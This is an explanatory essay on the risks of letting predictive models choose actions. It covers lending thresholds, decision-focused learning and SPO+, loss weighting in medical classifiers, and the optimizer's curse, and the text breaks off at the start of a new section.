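# Risks when predictive models are turned into autonomous decision makers

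## What changes when a forecast chooses the action

A predictive model uses data to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will default, how many beds a hospital will need on Friday, or how much electricity a cooling plant will use in the next hour. Often a person reads the estimate and decides what to do. Increasingly, software makes that decision too, and approves the loan or sets the pumps without a person in between. The model may be as accurate as before, but its errors now turn into actions, and the procedure that picks the action also determines which of the model's estimates matter. Operations research, statistics, medicine and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) have each worked on parts of this problem, mostly under different names.

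A *predictor* is a model trained to estimate an unknown quantity, or the probability of an event, from data. A car lender's predictor, for example, turns the facts on an application (income, credit score, the size of the loan against the value of the car) into a probability of default. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the lender observes to an action, such as "approve if the probability of default is below one in six". The *objective* is the quantity the policy is meant to maximize or minimize, such as profit, and it may differ from what the lender's owners want. An *optimizer* is the procedure that searches the available actions for the one the predictor scores best. It has only two actions to compare if the lender can just approve or refuse, but thousands if the lender can also vary the interest rate, amount and length of the loan.

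Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "agent", even among leading companies. OpenAI emphasizes completing tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes a language model's control over its own process and tools. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, cite Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, which covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts in it through effectors, and so would include a thermostat. A narrower definition is more useful for the risks at issue. Here, an agent is a system that chooses actions in the world in pursuit of a goal, usually over several steps.

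The usual set-up in machine learning leaves most of this out. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that the typical dataset holds features X and outcomes Y, and the task is to predict Y from X. In use there is also a decision D, and D can change Y. The full chain runs:

features → forecast → action → outcome → new data

A lender's model uses a loan application to forecast whether the applicant will repay, and a favorable forecast triggers approval. The borrower then repays the loan or doesn't, and the lender adds the repayment record to the data used to train its next model. An ordinary accuracy test covers only the step from application to forecast.

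### How much the machine decides

In the lightest form of delegation, a person reads the forecast and makes the decision. American judges often see a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and Liu and colleagues report that over 60% of the US population lives where courts use such tools. People can disregard such tools. In one large pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

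A threshold then triggers an action. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes how US car lenders use software to approve applications with a clean credit history and favourable terms, and to reject those with low scores or heavy debts. The software sends the rest, along with any that contain gaps or contradictions, to a credit analyst, who sees only these referred cases.

An optimizer compares many possible actions with each other, whereas a threshold compares one number with a cutoff. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an optimizer that controls cooling in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The software then searches billions of candidate combinations for the one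 with the lowest predicted consumption that satisfies a set of safety constraints.

An agent goes further by taking a series of actions. Feng and colleagues give the example of a user asking a system with a web browser, a code editor and a word processor to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The system drafts a plan, chooses what to read, fetches data and writes up the result. Each action changes the situation in which it takes the next one, so a badly chosen source early on can spoil the later work. A lending agent of this kind would set the loan's terms, decide when to chase a late payment and offer refinancing two years in.

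How much a system can do is separate from how much its owner lets it do. Google's system began in 2016 by giving recommendations, which operators checked and carried out by hand. They found this too much work, and by 2018 the software was setting the controls itself. Energy savings rose from 12% at the launch of direct control to around 30% nine months later. Google's engineers had narrowed the range of settings the system could use, excluded all low-confidence actions, and kept an override for the operators. Feng and colleagues illustrate the general point with five versions of an agent that have the same model, tools and request but differ in the user's role, which is operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of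 undersea equipment.

### Two ways to get an action out of a predictor

One way to turn forecasts into decisions is to list candidate actions, forecast the outcome of each and choose the one with the best forecast. Google's cooling system works like this. A lender would be doing the same if it forecast the profit on every possible offer to an applicant and made the offer with the highest forecast.

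The other way is to forecast what a capable agent would do, and do that. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can predict a chess grandmaster's moves, and so becomes a chess player when those moves are played. A lender could likewise train a model on the files of its best loan officer and approve whatever the model predicts the officer would approve, without forecasting profit. AI assistants built on language models rely a good deal on this method, since the underlying model learns to predict text that people wrote, though developers then train it further on its own outputs.

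The two ways fail differently. Scoring outcomes can lead to actions no person would have tried, which may turn out better or worse depending on how accurate the forecasts for them are. Imitation stays closer to human practice but can go wrong even when the predictions are as accurate as the data allow. Suppose the loan officer phones employers before deciding, but the files don't record the calls. Out of 100 applications that look identical on paper, the officer approves the right 50. From the files alone, a model can do no better than give each a 50% chance of approval, and acting on that prediction means approving 50 at random.

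### How well acting on forecasts works

Acting on a forecast is often better than acting without one. The evidence goes back to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 yes-or-no factors and added up the points. His totals predicted who would violate parole at least as well as two prison psychiatrists did. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) follows the literature from Burgess to a meta-analysis of 136 predictions that Grove and colleagues published in 2000. Mechanical rules beat human judgment by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two methods were within about five points of each other in 48%, and human judgment was substantially better in fewer than 6%.

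Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, estimated that credit scoring raised one large car lender's profits by roughly a thousand dollars per loan, partly by screening out risky borrowers and partly by steering more generous loans to safe ones. Another car lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications to either software or human underwriters, which led to about 140,000 loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the software's loans were 10.2% more profitable and that their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower. Better forecasting is probably only part of the explanation. The lender imposed stricter terms on loans above 125% of the car's value, and human underwriters wrote cheap loans to risky borrowers just under that line, where the software's advantage was much larger. On simple, low-risk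 loans, the two performed about equally.

Whether it is safe to let a forecast choose the action depends on the circumstances. Recht attributes the statistical rules' record to four conditions: there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, the future resembles the past, and success is measured on average over many cases.

At the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, the share of loans approved by software jumps at certain credit-score cutoffs, so Khoei compared loans just above and just below them. Before COVID-19, there was no significant difference in defaults between automated and human underwriting. Afterwards, the automated loans were more likely to default, by 3.6 percentage points within a year and 14.3 within three years. The size of these effects should be treated with some caution, because only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing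 a cutoff also changed whether software or a person handled the loan in only about 8 cases in 100, so the method greatly magnifies a small difference. The direction is more believable, because lenders that had automated everything also did worse than lenders that had kept some human underwriters. Those underwriters had cut loan sizes and given less weight to credit scores that payment holidays had inflated.

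### One lender, from application to retraining

Suppose a loan earns the lender $1,000 if the borrower repays and costs it $5,000 if the borrower defaults. At a default probability of p, the expected profit is

1,000(1 − p) − 5,000p = 1,000 − 6,000p,

which is positive when p is below one in six, or about 16.7%. The policy is to approve anyone whose forecast falls below that line.

Some forecast errors cost nothing because they don't change the decision. If an applicant's true risk is 2% and the forecast is 8%, the lender approves the loan either way. If the true risk is 18% and the forecast is 15%, the error is half as large, but it leads the lender to approve a loan that loses $80 on average. That $80 is the *decision loss*, the extra cost of acting on the forecast rather than on the true risk.

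A good test score does not rule such losses out, because of what it averages over. A standard test computes

(1/N) Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ),

where pᵢ is the forecast for past case i, yᵢ is what happened, and S is a scoring rule such as the squared difference. Every past case counts equally. The lender's profit depends only on the applicants it approves, and it approves them because their forecasts are low.

Suppose 1,000 applicants all have a true default risk of 20%. The model gives 900 of them a forecast of 20%, another 50 a forecast of 10%, and the last 50 a forecast of 30%. The average forecast is exactly right, and the average error is one percentage point. But the policy approves only the 50 people whose risk the model understates. The lender expects to make $400 on each loan but loses $200. The effect is weaker in real applicant pools because they include many people who really are safe, but the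 mechanism is general. A version of it is called the *optimizer's curse*, in which the action with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated. An overall average can also hide differences between groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform and found lower profits on loans to men and to Black borrowers than on loans to other groups.

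If the lender also chooses the loan terms, there are 4,000 possible offers per applicant with twenty interest rates, twenty loan amounts and ten lengths. Past underwriters will have used a small fraction of them. The model still produces a prediction for a seven-year loan at 140% of the car's value, even if the company has never made such a loan. Such a case is *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the cases in the training data. If the prediction is too favourable, the search may well pick that offer.

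A model can also be trained to predict the wrong outcome. A lender might use defaults within twelve months because it doesn't want to wait five years to see whether a five-year loan is repaid. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied human examiners whose employer judged them on a similar short-term measure. Their decisions showed no sign of bias by that measure but were biased against immigrant and older applicants by the firm's own measure of long-run profit. A decision rule based on forecasts of long-run profit could both raise profits and remove the bias.

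A lender that chooses loan terms also has to know how those terms affect default. If past underwriters gave the largest loans to their safest customers, the data will show few defaults on large loans. An optimizer working from that pattern would offer everyone more money, which would push some borrowers into default. Liu and colleagues use an umbrella and a drug to distinguish decisions that need only a prediction from those that need a causal estimate. A forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one has no effect on the rain. Prescribing a drug requires estimating how the patient would fare both with it and without it, and nobody ever observes both outcomes. Approving or refusing a loan on fixed terms is close to the umbrella case, because the lender knows a refusal earns nothing, while setting the terms is much closer to the drug case.

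A lender's decisions shape the outcomes that become training data for its next model. A high interest rate, charged because the model forecast a high risk of default, can help cause the default (an instance of *performative prediction*, in which the forecast changes what it forecasts). Applicants whom the lender refuses have no loan to repay, so they add no repayment data. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) shows that a model trained only on the loans that were made gives worse results, in both fairness and benefit, than a policy that accounts for the missing data, and argues that such a policy should not exclude any kind of applicant entirely. The missing data makes overestimates of risk harder to correct than underestimates. If the model puts the default risk of people in some town at 10% when it is really 30%, the lender makes the loans, more of them default than forecast,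 and the next model corrects the mistake. If the model puts the risk at 30% when it is really 10%, the lender refuses them all, gives up $400 of expected profit on each, and collects no data that could show the forecast was wrong.

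## Why better forecasts can give worse decisions

A lender can decide on a loan by comparing one forecast with a cutoff, but a delivery company planning a van's route needs a travel time forecast for every road the van might take, and its software must then find the quickest route. The usual method, called *predict-then-optimize*, is to forecast the unknown quantities and feed the forecasts to an optimizer as if they were true. This lets one team work on forecast accuracy while another works on the optimizer. With perfect forecasts, the optimizer would find the best route. But real forecasts always contain errors, and a set of forecasts with smaller errors can lead to a slower route.

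### Scoring a forecast by its decision

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed scoring forecasts by their decision loss, which they define as

c·w∗(ĉ) − c·w∗(c).

Here c lists the true costs, such as the minutes each road really takes, and ĉ lists the forecasts. A decision w has a 1 for every road on the chosen route and a 0 for every other road. To get c·w, multiply each cost by the matching entry in w and add the results, which gives the route's true time. The route w∗(ĉ) would be quickest if the forecasts were right, and w∗(c) really is quickest. The first term is therefore the time the van takes, and the second is the time it would have taken if the company had known the true costs. The difference is never negative, and it is zero whenever the forecasts lead to the best route, even if the forecasts are very wrong.

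Suppose the company knows that the ring road takes 10 minutes but has to forecast the time for the route through town, which is really 9 minutes. If it forecasts 10.5, it is wrong by 1.5 minutes and sends the van round the ring road, for a decision loss of 10 − 9 = 1 minute. If it forecasts 5, it is wrong by 4 minutes but sends the van through town, for a decision loss of 9 − 9 = 0. The forecast of 10.5 is more accurate by any standard measure, but it leads to the worse decision because the choice of route depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 10.

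A single forecast like that might be bad luck, but a model can make the same kind of mistake systematically. Suppose the time through town depends on traffic, and the ring road always takes 15 minutes. The company fits a straight line to past journeys by *least squares*, which finds the line with the smallest total squared error.

| Traffic level | True minutes through town | Least-squares line | Alternative line |
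|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| 4 | 26 | 24 | 22 |

The least-squares line has a total squared error of 14, compared with 34 for the alternative. But at traffic level 2, the least-squares line forecasts 16 minutes for a journey that takes 14, so the van takes the ring road and loses a minute. The alternative leads to the right choice at every level. True times rise along a curve, so every straight line is wrong somewhere, but the alternative's large errors are at levels 0 and 4, where the choice is obvious anyway.

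Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate the effect with 20 data points and two routes. Their least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so anyone relying on them would choose the wrong route over a wide range of conditions. The lines they fitted to minimize decision loss look nothing like the data but lead to no wrong decisions on those 20 points.

### When an average is enough

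Journey times also vary from day to day in ways no model can foresee. Suppose the ring road takes 10 minutes again, and the route through town takes 6 minutes on three days out of four and 18 on the fourth, which averages 9. If the company wants to minimize total driving time, the average is all it needs. The cost of a route is a plain sum of road times, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

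E[c·w] = E[c]·w,

where E means the average over everything that might happen. An objective like this is *linear* in the unknown costs. It makes no difference how widely the times vary, or whether two roads tend to jam on the same day.

Even a perfect forecast of the average leaves some decision loss. A van driver who knew each morning's traffic would go through town on good days and take the ring road on bad ones, averaging 7 minutes instead of 9. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mo Liu, 2026) shows that no forecast made from the same information can reduce the loss below this 2-minute gap. Any further loss equals the decision loss calculated from average travel times. A forecast of 10.5 minutes for the town route adds 1 minute of loss, because the driver then takes the ring road every day.

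Predicting the average is not enough to choose well when the objective isn't linear in the predicted quantity. For a van that has to catch a ferry leaving in 12 minutes, the route through town is faster on average but misses the ferry one day in four, while the ring road never misses it.

The textbook example is the newsvendor, who must order papers before knowing how many customers will come. Suppose demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Each missed sale costs the vendor 9, and each unsold paper costs 1. Averaged over all days, an order of 100 falls short by about 8 papers and leaves about 8 unsold, so the expected cost is about 8 × 9 + 8 × 1 = 80.

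Each extra paper saves 9 if a customer turns up for it and wastes 1 if nobody does, so it is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above one in ten. The best order is therefore the 90% quantile of demand, the number that demand stays below 90% of the time, which is about 126. (In general, the right quantile is the shortage cost divided by the sum of the shortage and leftover costs.) That order falls short by 0.95 papers on average and leaves 26.6 over, for an expected cost of about 35. As a forecast of demand, 126 is worse than 100, with a root-mean-square error of about 33 papers against 20, but ordering 126 costs less than half as much as ordering 100.

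The vendor could train a model to output 126 directly, or forecast the whole distribution of demand and calculate the order from it. The direct method isn't always possible. Liu describes cases with several products in which no single set of demand forecasts would lead the optimizer to the best order. A similar problem arises when the unknown quantity determines which plans are feasible, since a plan that only just meets average demand will fail on many days when demand is above average.

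### Putting the optimizer inside the training

*Decision-focused learning* trains a predictor to reduce decision loss instead of forecast error. In ordinary training, the procedure compares the model's forecast with the truth and uses calculus to compute the *gradient*, which is how much the error would change if each of the model's weights moved slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

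Decision-focused training adds the optimizer to this loop. For each past case, the model forecasts the costs and the optimizer finds the best decision for those forecasts. The true costs, which are known by then, give the decision loss. To adjust the weights, the procedure needs the gradient of that loss, which is a product of three parts:

(change in loss per change in decision) × (change in decision per change in forecast) × (change in forecast per change in weights).

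A small change in the forecast usually doesn't change the decision. If the forecast for the route through town falls from 10.5 to 10.4, the van still takes the ring road and loses a minute. The loss is 1 for every forecast above 10 and 0 for every forecast below it. Its slope is zero everywhere except at 10, where the loss jumps and the slope is undefined, so the gradient can't be used to work out which way to move the forecast.

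The same thing happens in any *linear program*, a problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The set of allowed decisions has finitely many corners, and the best solution always lies at one of them, so a small change in the forecasts either doesn't change the decision or makes it jump to another corner. Liu proves that averaging over many possible true costs doesn't smooth out these jumps, because the decision depends only on the forecast.

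A common way round the problem is to train on a *surrogate*, a different loss that slopes in a useful direction. Elmachtoub and Grigas built one called SPO+ (SPO stands for "smart predict, then optimize"):

max over w of [(c − 2ĉ)·w] + 2ĉ·w∗(c) − c·w∗(c),

where the maximum runs over all allowed decisions. In the two-route case, with a forecast of f minutes for the route through town, the formula reduces to 2f − 19 when f is above 9.5, and to zero otherwise. A forecast of 10.5 has a loss of 2 and a slope of 2, so training pushes the forecast down. It keeps pushing until the forecast reaches 9.5, halfway between the true time and the ring road's, which leaves a margin. A forecast of 5 has a loss of zero, and training leaves it alone. SPO+ is never smaller than the decision loss, so a low SPO+ loss guarantees a low decision loss.

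Each training step solves the route problem again with costs of 2ĉ − c, where ĉ is the forecast cost and c is the true cost. This doubles each forecast's error, so a forecast of 10.5 for a true cost of 9 becomes 12. If the optimizer still finds the right route with these costs, the forecasts stay the same. Otherwise, training lowers the forecasts along the right route and raises them along the wrong one.

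Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that minimizing SPO+ also minimizes decision loss when the distribution of costs is fully known, continuous and symmetric about its mean. Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, extended this result to finite data by bounding how much decision loss can remain once the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum. The symmetry condition is restrictive because some costs, such as journey times, tend to be lopsided. A road can easily be an hour slower than usual but not an hour faster.

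Other methods smooth the decision itself. One adds a small curved term to the objective, so the best solution moves gradually between corners instead of jumping. Another adds random noise to the forecasts many times and averages the resulting decisions. As the forecast for the town route falls from 11 to 9, that route is the best choice in a growing share of the noisy copies, and that share has a usable slope.

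### How much it helps

*Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) compares ten decision-focused methods with ordinary training on seven problems. In a shortest-path problem on a 5-by-5 grid, the predictor was always linear, but the true relation between the inputs and the road costs ranged from linear to a polynomial of degree 8. This controlled how badly the model fitted the data. When the true relation was linear, ordinary training gave the lowest decision loss, SPO+ came close behind, and the other methods did considerably worse. At degree 8, all but one of the decision-focused methods beat ordinary training.

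Decision-focused training helped most on terrain maps from the computer game Warcraft II, where a neural network had to estimate from a picture how hard each square was to cross. Every decision-focused method that could be run on these maps beat ordinary training, whose results got worse as the maps grew. A longer path involves more choices, so the same average error has more chances to change one of them. Decision-focused methods had less of an advantage on the other problems. In choosing an investment portfolio, ordinary training did very well, SPO+ was slightly better in most versions, and four decision-focused methods were clearly worse. No method was best on every problem, though SPO+ was consistently among the better ones.

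Liu's explanation fits this pattern. Decision-focused learning can do better than training on squared error when the model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its weights matches the real relationship, as with a straight line and curved data. Such a model must be wrong somewhere, and training on decisions moves the errors to where they do little harm. When the model is *well specified*, so that some setting of its weights is right, this trade-off disappears, and decision-focused learning can need more data to find the right weights because decision loss discards information about the forecasts. Forecasts of 10.5 and 30 for the route through town have the same decision loss, though the first is nearly right and the second is far off. Squared error uses the size of every miss, so each past journey provides more information for training.

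A linear model isn't automatically a candidate for decision-focused training, and even a neural network can be misspecified, as the Warcraft results show. The amount of data matters too. Mandi and colleagues mention a delivery-routing project with fewer than 200 training cases, in which some of them found decision-focused training no better than ordinary training. They attribute this to the lack of data.

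Decision-focused training is also slower and less stable. On a job-scheduling problem, Mandi and colleagues found that SPO+ and three other methods took almost 100 times as long per pass through the data as ordinary training, because they solve an optimization problem for every case. Methods that mostly reused stored solutions were much faster. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) found that the gradients of forecast error and decision loss conflicted most of the time on a budget-allocation problem. The forecast-error gradient was often around 100 times larger, so simply adding the two would give something close to ordinary training.

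Some evidence comes from real markets. In *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets*, Wang and Hasuike (2026) tested SPO+ on US exchange-traded funds from 2015 to 2025, with simple linear predictors and monthly trading. They report better risk-adjusted returns than predict-then-optimize, including during the market fall of 2020. But their basic version sometimes put most of the money into a single fund, so they had to add a penalty on concentrated holdings. The basic version's objective was return alone, and training a predictor on decisions can't make it account for risk that the objective leaves out.

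Decisions made in sequence are harder still, because the forecasts must cover how the world responds as well as what things cost. A stock-control model might forecast that every delivery arrives the next day. A plan based on that forecast needs almost no spare stock, so its predicted earnings can be higher than any plan could achieve with real deliveries. Training the model to maximize predicted earnings would push it towards the false forecast. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by penalizing plans that break the true dynamics. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of decisions made in sequence. The paper reports lower decision loss than both predict-then-optimize and an earlier decision-focused method on several tasks. The correction needs the true dynamics for every training case, which an agent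 working in an unfamiliar setting won't have.

### What happens to the forecasts

A model trained on decision loss may no longer give accurate estimates, because multiplying every forecast by ten leaves that loss unchanged. The van goes through town whether the forecasts are 10 minutes for the ring road and 5 for the town, or 100 and 50. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out an extreme case in which every forecast is zero and all routes tie. If the loss were calculated from the best of the tied routes, this useless model would get a perfect score, so their definition uses the worst.

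SPO+ depends on the scale of the forecasts, and with a flexible model and plenty of data, its forecasts should be close to the true averages. But its advantage is largest when the model is misspecified, and in that case it works by moving the forecasts away from the best fit to the data.

That would be harmless if the optimizer were the only user of the forecasts, but it rarely is. A dispatcher might promise a customer delivery in the 5 minutes shown on the screen. Google's engineers excluded low-confidence actions from their cooling system, and such a check works only if the model's estimates are accurate. Comparing forecasts with outcomes is also one of the simplest ways to notice that a model has become outdated, but it fails if the forecasts never matched the outcomes.

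Honest forecasts only partly solve the monitoring problem. Liu points out that standard measures of change in the data, such as KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), don't reflect the effect on decisions. A large change in costs may leave every decision the same, while a small one near a decision boundary may reverse many.

Decision-focused training also builds the objective into the model, where it is harder to correct. Suppose the newsvendor's shortage cost falls from 9 to 1. A vendor with a forecast of the whole distribution can work out the new best order, 100, at an average cost of about 16. A model trained to output 126 will keep doing so until someone retrains it, at an average cost of about 28. Mistakes in the original costs are easier to find in one line of an optimizer's code than in the weights of a neural network. A single forecast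 often serves several purposes with different costs, such as ordering stock and planning shifts. Mandi and colleagues note that existing methods usually tailor a model to one optimization task, and they list its performance on similar but different tasks as an open question.

Someone may also tamper with the inputs. *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) tested models trained with ten decision-focused methods and with ordinary training by making small changes to their inputs, chosen to do as much damage as possible. One attack aimed to increase forecast error and the other to increase decision loss. The portfolio and Warcraft models were mostly robust. On the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit), the models that made the best decisions before the attacks were the most robust to the attack on forecasts and the least robust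 to the attack on decisions.

Across three problems, Farhat found that models which decide well with forecasts far from the true values tended to be more vulnerable, and offers this pattern as a hypothesis. The comparison with ordinary training is incomplete because Farhat tested those models only against the attack on forecasts. Robustness varied a great deal between methods, so a good result for one is little evidence that another is robust.

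Training a model on both decision loss and prediction error is a partial remedy for forecasts that don't reflect the data. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest mixing decision loss with squared error to avoid fitted lines that bear little resemblance to the data. Jeon and colleagues rescale the gradients of the two losses so that neither dominates, and start training in a direction halfway between them. In one version, the direction gradually shifts towards decision loss during training. They report lower decision loss and steadier training than other methods on three problems. Mixing the losses still doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts, and the version that ends up following decision loss gives the least protection against inaccurate ones.

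### Training on the human's own trade-off

A simpler and common way to build a decision into a predictor is to weight errors during training by the harm they cause. For example, developers make the training loss penalize missed cases of pneumonia more heavily than false alarms, because a missed case can kill a patient while a false alarm is an inconvenience. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that this weighting gave worse results by the developers' own standard.

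They trained neural networks to diagnose conditions from chest X-rays and to classify the small photographs in CIFAR, a standard set of labeled images. In the main experiments, one class counted 99 times as much as any other. Some networks trained directly on a loss with the 99-to-1 weights. Others trained on the ordinary loss, which treats all classes alike, and the researchers applied the weights to the finished predictions. If a network gives class y a probability of q_y, and that class has weight w_y, the adjusted prediction is

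w_y q_y / Σ w_k q_k,

where the sum runs over all the classes. With just two classes, a 5% probability of pneumonia becomes (99 × 0.05) / (99 × 0.05 + 0.95), or 84%. The adjusted number is no longer the chance that the patient is ill. It passes 50% when the original probability passes 1%, which is where a 99-to-1 trade-off says to treat the patient as ill.

The researchers then scored both sets of networks by the 99-to-1 loss on test images, averaging over five training runs. Lower is better.

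| Class with 99 times the weight | Weights used in training | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

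Applying the weights after training did better than weighted training every time. In every case except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. A further test on the X-rays, with weights that compensated for how rare each condition was, gave a 3.7% reduction.

The differences were smaller for the final classifications, since a better probability often leads to the same diagnosis. Autor and colleagues scored the classifications by the weighted share of correct answers. Applying the weights after training raised the score by 5.8% for pneumonia and 2.3% for pneumothorax, made no difference for cardiomegaly or infiltration, and added less than 1% on the photographs. Earlier research on two-class classifiers had mostly found that it made little difference whether weights were applied during or after training.

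Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating *learning*, which is extracting information from the X-ray, from *choosing*, which is turning that information into an output. The 99-to-1 loss gives the right incentive for choosing, because the network minimizes the loss by raising its prediction of pneumonia to the adjusted value above. But the same loss weakens the incentive to learn. The best output is 92% for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia, 99% for one with a 50% chance and 99.9% for one with a 90% chance. These outputs are so close that telling the patients apart does little to reduce the loss.

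Suppose, for example, that half the patients in a group have pneumonia, and the network learns to split them into two equal groups with risks of 90% and 10%. The ordinary loss falls by 53%, but the 99-to-1 loss falls by only 31%. Making all the weights larger wouldn't help, because engineers would have to shrink the training steps to match. But Autor and colleagues note that weighting increases the incentive to learn when probabilities are already extreme, so it could conceivably be the better choice on tasks where early learning is very easy.

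A simpler explanation for part of the gap may be that the weighted network learns mostly from a tenth of its pictures. Cats make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, and with 99 times the weight of any other class, they carry about 92% of the total weight. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical argument for equal weights and find it inadequate, because networks trained without class weights did worse than weighted ones until the researchers adjusted their predictions. That shows the adjustment is essential, but one would expect this under either explanation.

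The lender in the earlier example already uses the approach these results support. Its costs affect only the cutoff, so if they change, it adjusts the cutoff without changing the model.

The result applies only partly to decision-focused learning. Both methods put the stakes of a decision into the training loss, and both can weaken the incentive to learn. Decision loss weakens it more, because it doesn't reward improving a forecast that already leads to the right choice. SPO+ restores some of that reward near the boundary between two decisions, but it still doesn't correct a forecast of 5 minutes for a journey that takes 9.

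Autor and colleagues studied classification with flexible networks, and did not cover sequences of decisions or changes in the data over time. Their remedy also requires a formula that turns good probabilities into the best decision. When the objective is linear, the equivalent remedy is predict-then-optimize, because the optimizer needs only good averages. In the newsvendor problem, it is a forecast of the whole distribution of demand. With thousands of related quantities, such a forecast may be too hard to learn or too slow to optimize over, which strengthens the case for training on the decision directly.

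The Warcraft benchmark also limits how far the result generalizes. There, too, a neural network made the predictions, and training it for accuracy and optimizing afterwards did much worse than training it on decisions. Knowing that a model is a neural network is therefore not enough to choose between the methods. The better default is still to train for accuracy and apply the objective afterwards, because the forecasts can then be used for other purposes and the objective is easy to change. A company that finds that training on decisions gives lower decision loss on held-out cases could still run a second model trained for accuracy, so that people can check its forecasts.

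## How choosing the best forecast selects its errors

Even if a model is trained for accuracy, the objective is applied afterwards, and the forecast for every action is right on average, the forecast for the action an optimizer picks will still tend to be too high. An action can rank first because it is good or because the model has overestimated it, and usually both are partly true. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that a decision maker who takes such forecasts at face value should expect to be disappointed.

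### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose action i has a true value μᵢ and a forecast Vᵢ, and every forecast is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions, E[Vᵢ], equals μᵢ. Let w be the action with the highest forecast and b the action that is really best. Then

E[V_w] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_w].

The first step holds because the winner's forecast is at least as high as any other, including b's. The second holds because b's forecast is unbiased, and the third because no action is worth more than the best one. So the winner's forecast is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if forecast errors sometimes make a worse action the winner. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same result from Jensen's inequality and relates it to overfitting, where a model learns the noise in its training data along with the pattern.

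The proof needs no assumption about the shape of the errors, but the average overestimate depends on the size of the errors and the gaps between the actions' true values. With three equally good actions and forecast errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest forecast is too high by 0.85 on average. If the true values are 1 apart, the excess falls to 0.54. If they are 2 apart, it falls to 0.21, and the best action has the highest forecast 92% of the time. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these figures, replacing the last two excesses in the original paper, which were only 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error. An error that all the forecasts share doesn't contribute to the curse, because it can't change which action is chosen.

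The number of actions also matters. Suppose true values and forecast errors both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Differences between forecasts are then half real and half error, so an action with a forecast of 3 is worth 1.5 on average.

| Actions compared | Winner's forecast | Winner's true value | Value of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
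| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

A wider search finds better actions here, but the disappointment grows as well.

Auction theorists call a closely related effect the *winner's curse*. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives the example of an item worth $10 to everyone, where each bid is $10 plus or minus a random error. If the errors have a standard deviation of $2 and there are ten bidders, the highest bid averages about $13. No bidder is biased, but the winning bid is too high on average because the item goes to whoever overestimated its value most.

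The effect can be large in realistic problems. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied algorithms that match refugees to cities to increase employment. They built artificial data that closely resembled the real data, except that no assignment could do better than a random one. A published matching algorithm still appeared to raise employment by around 60% when scored with a model's predictions of who would find work where. Published estimates for real refugees, made in a similar way, ranged from 22% to 75%. The real algorithms may still help, and the researchers behind one of them have since established gains without relying on such predictions.

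### When it makes the choice worse

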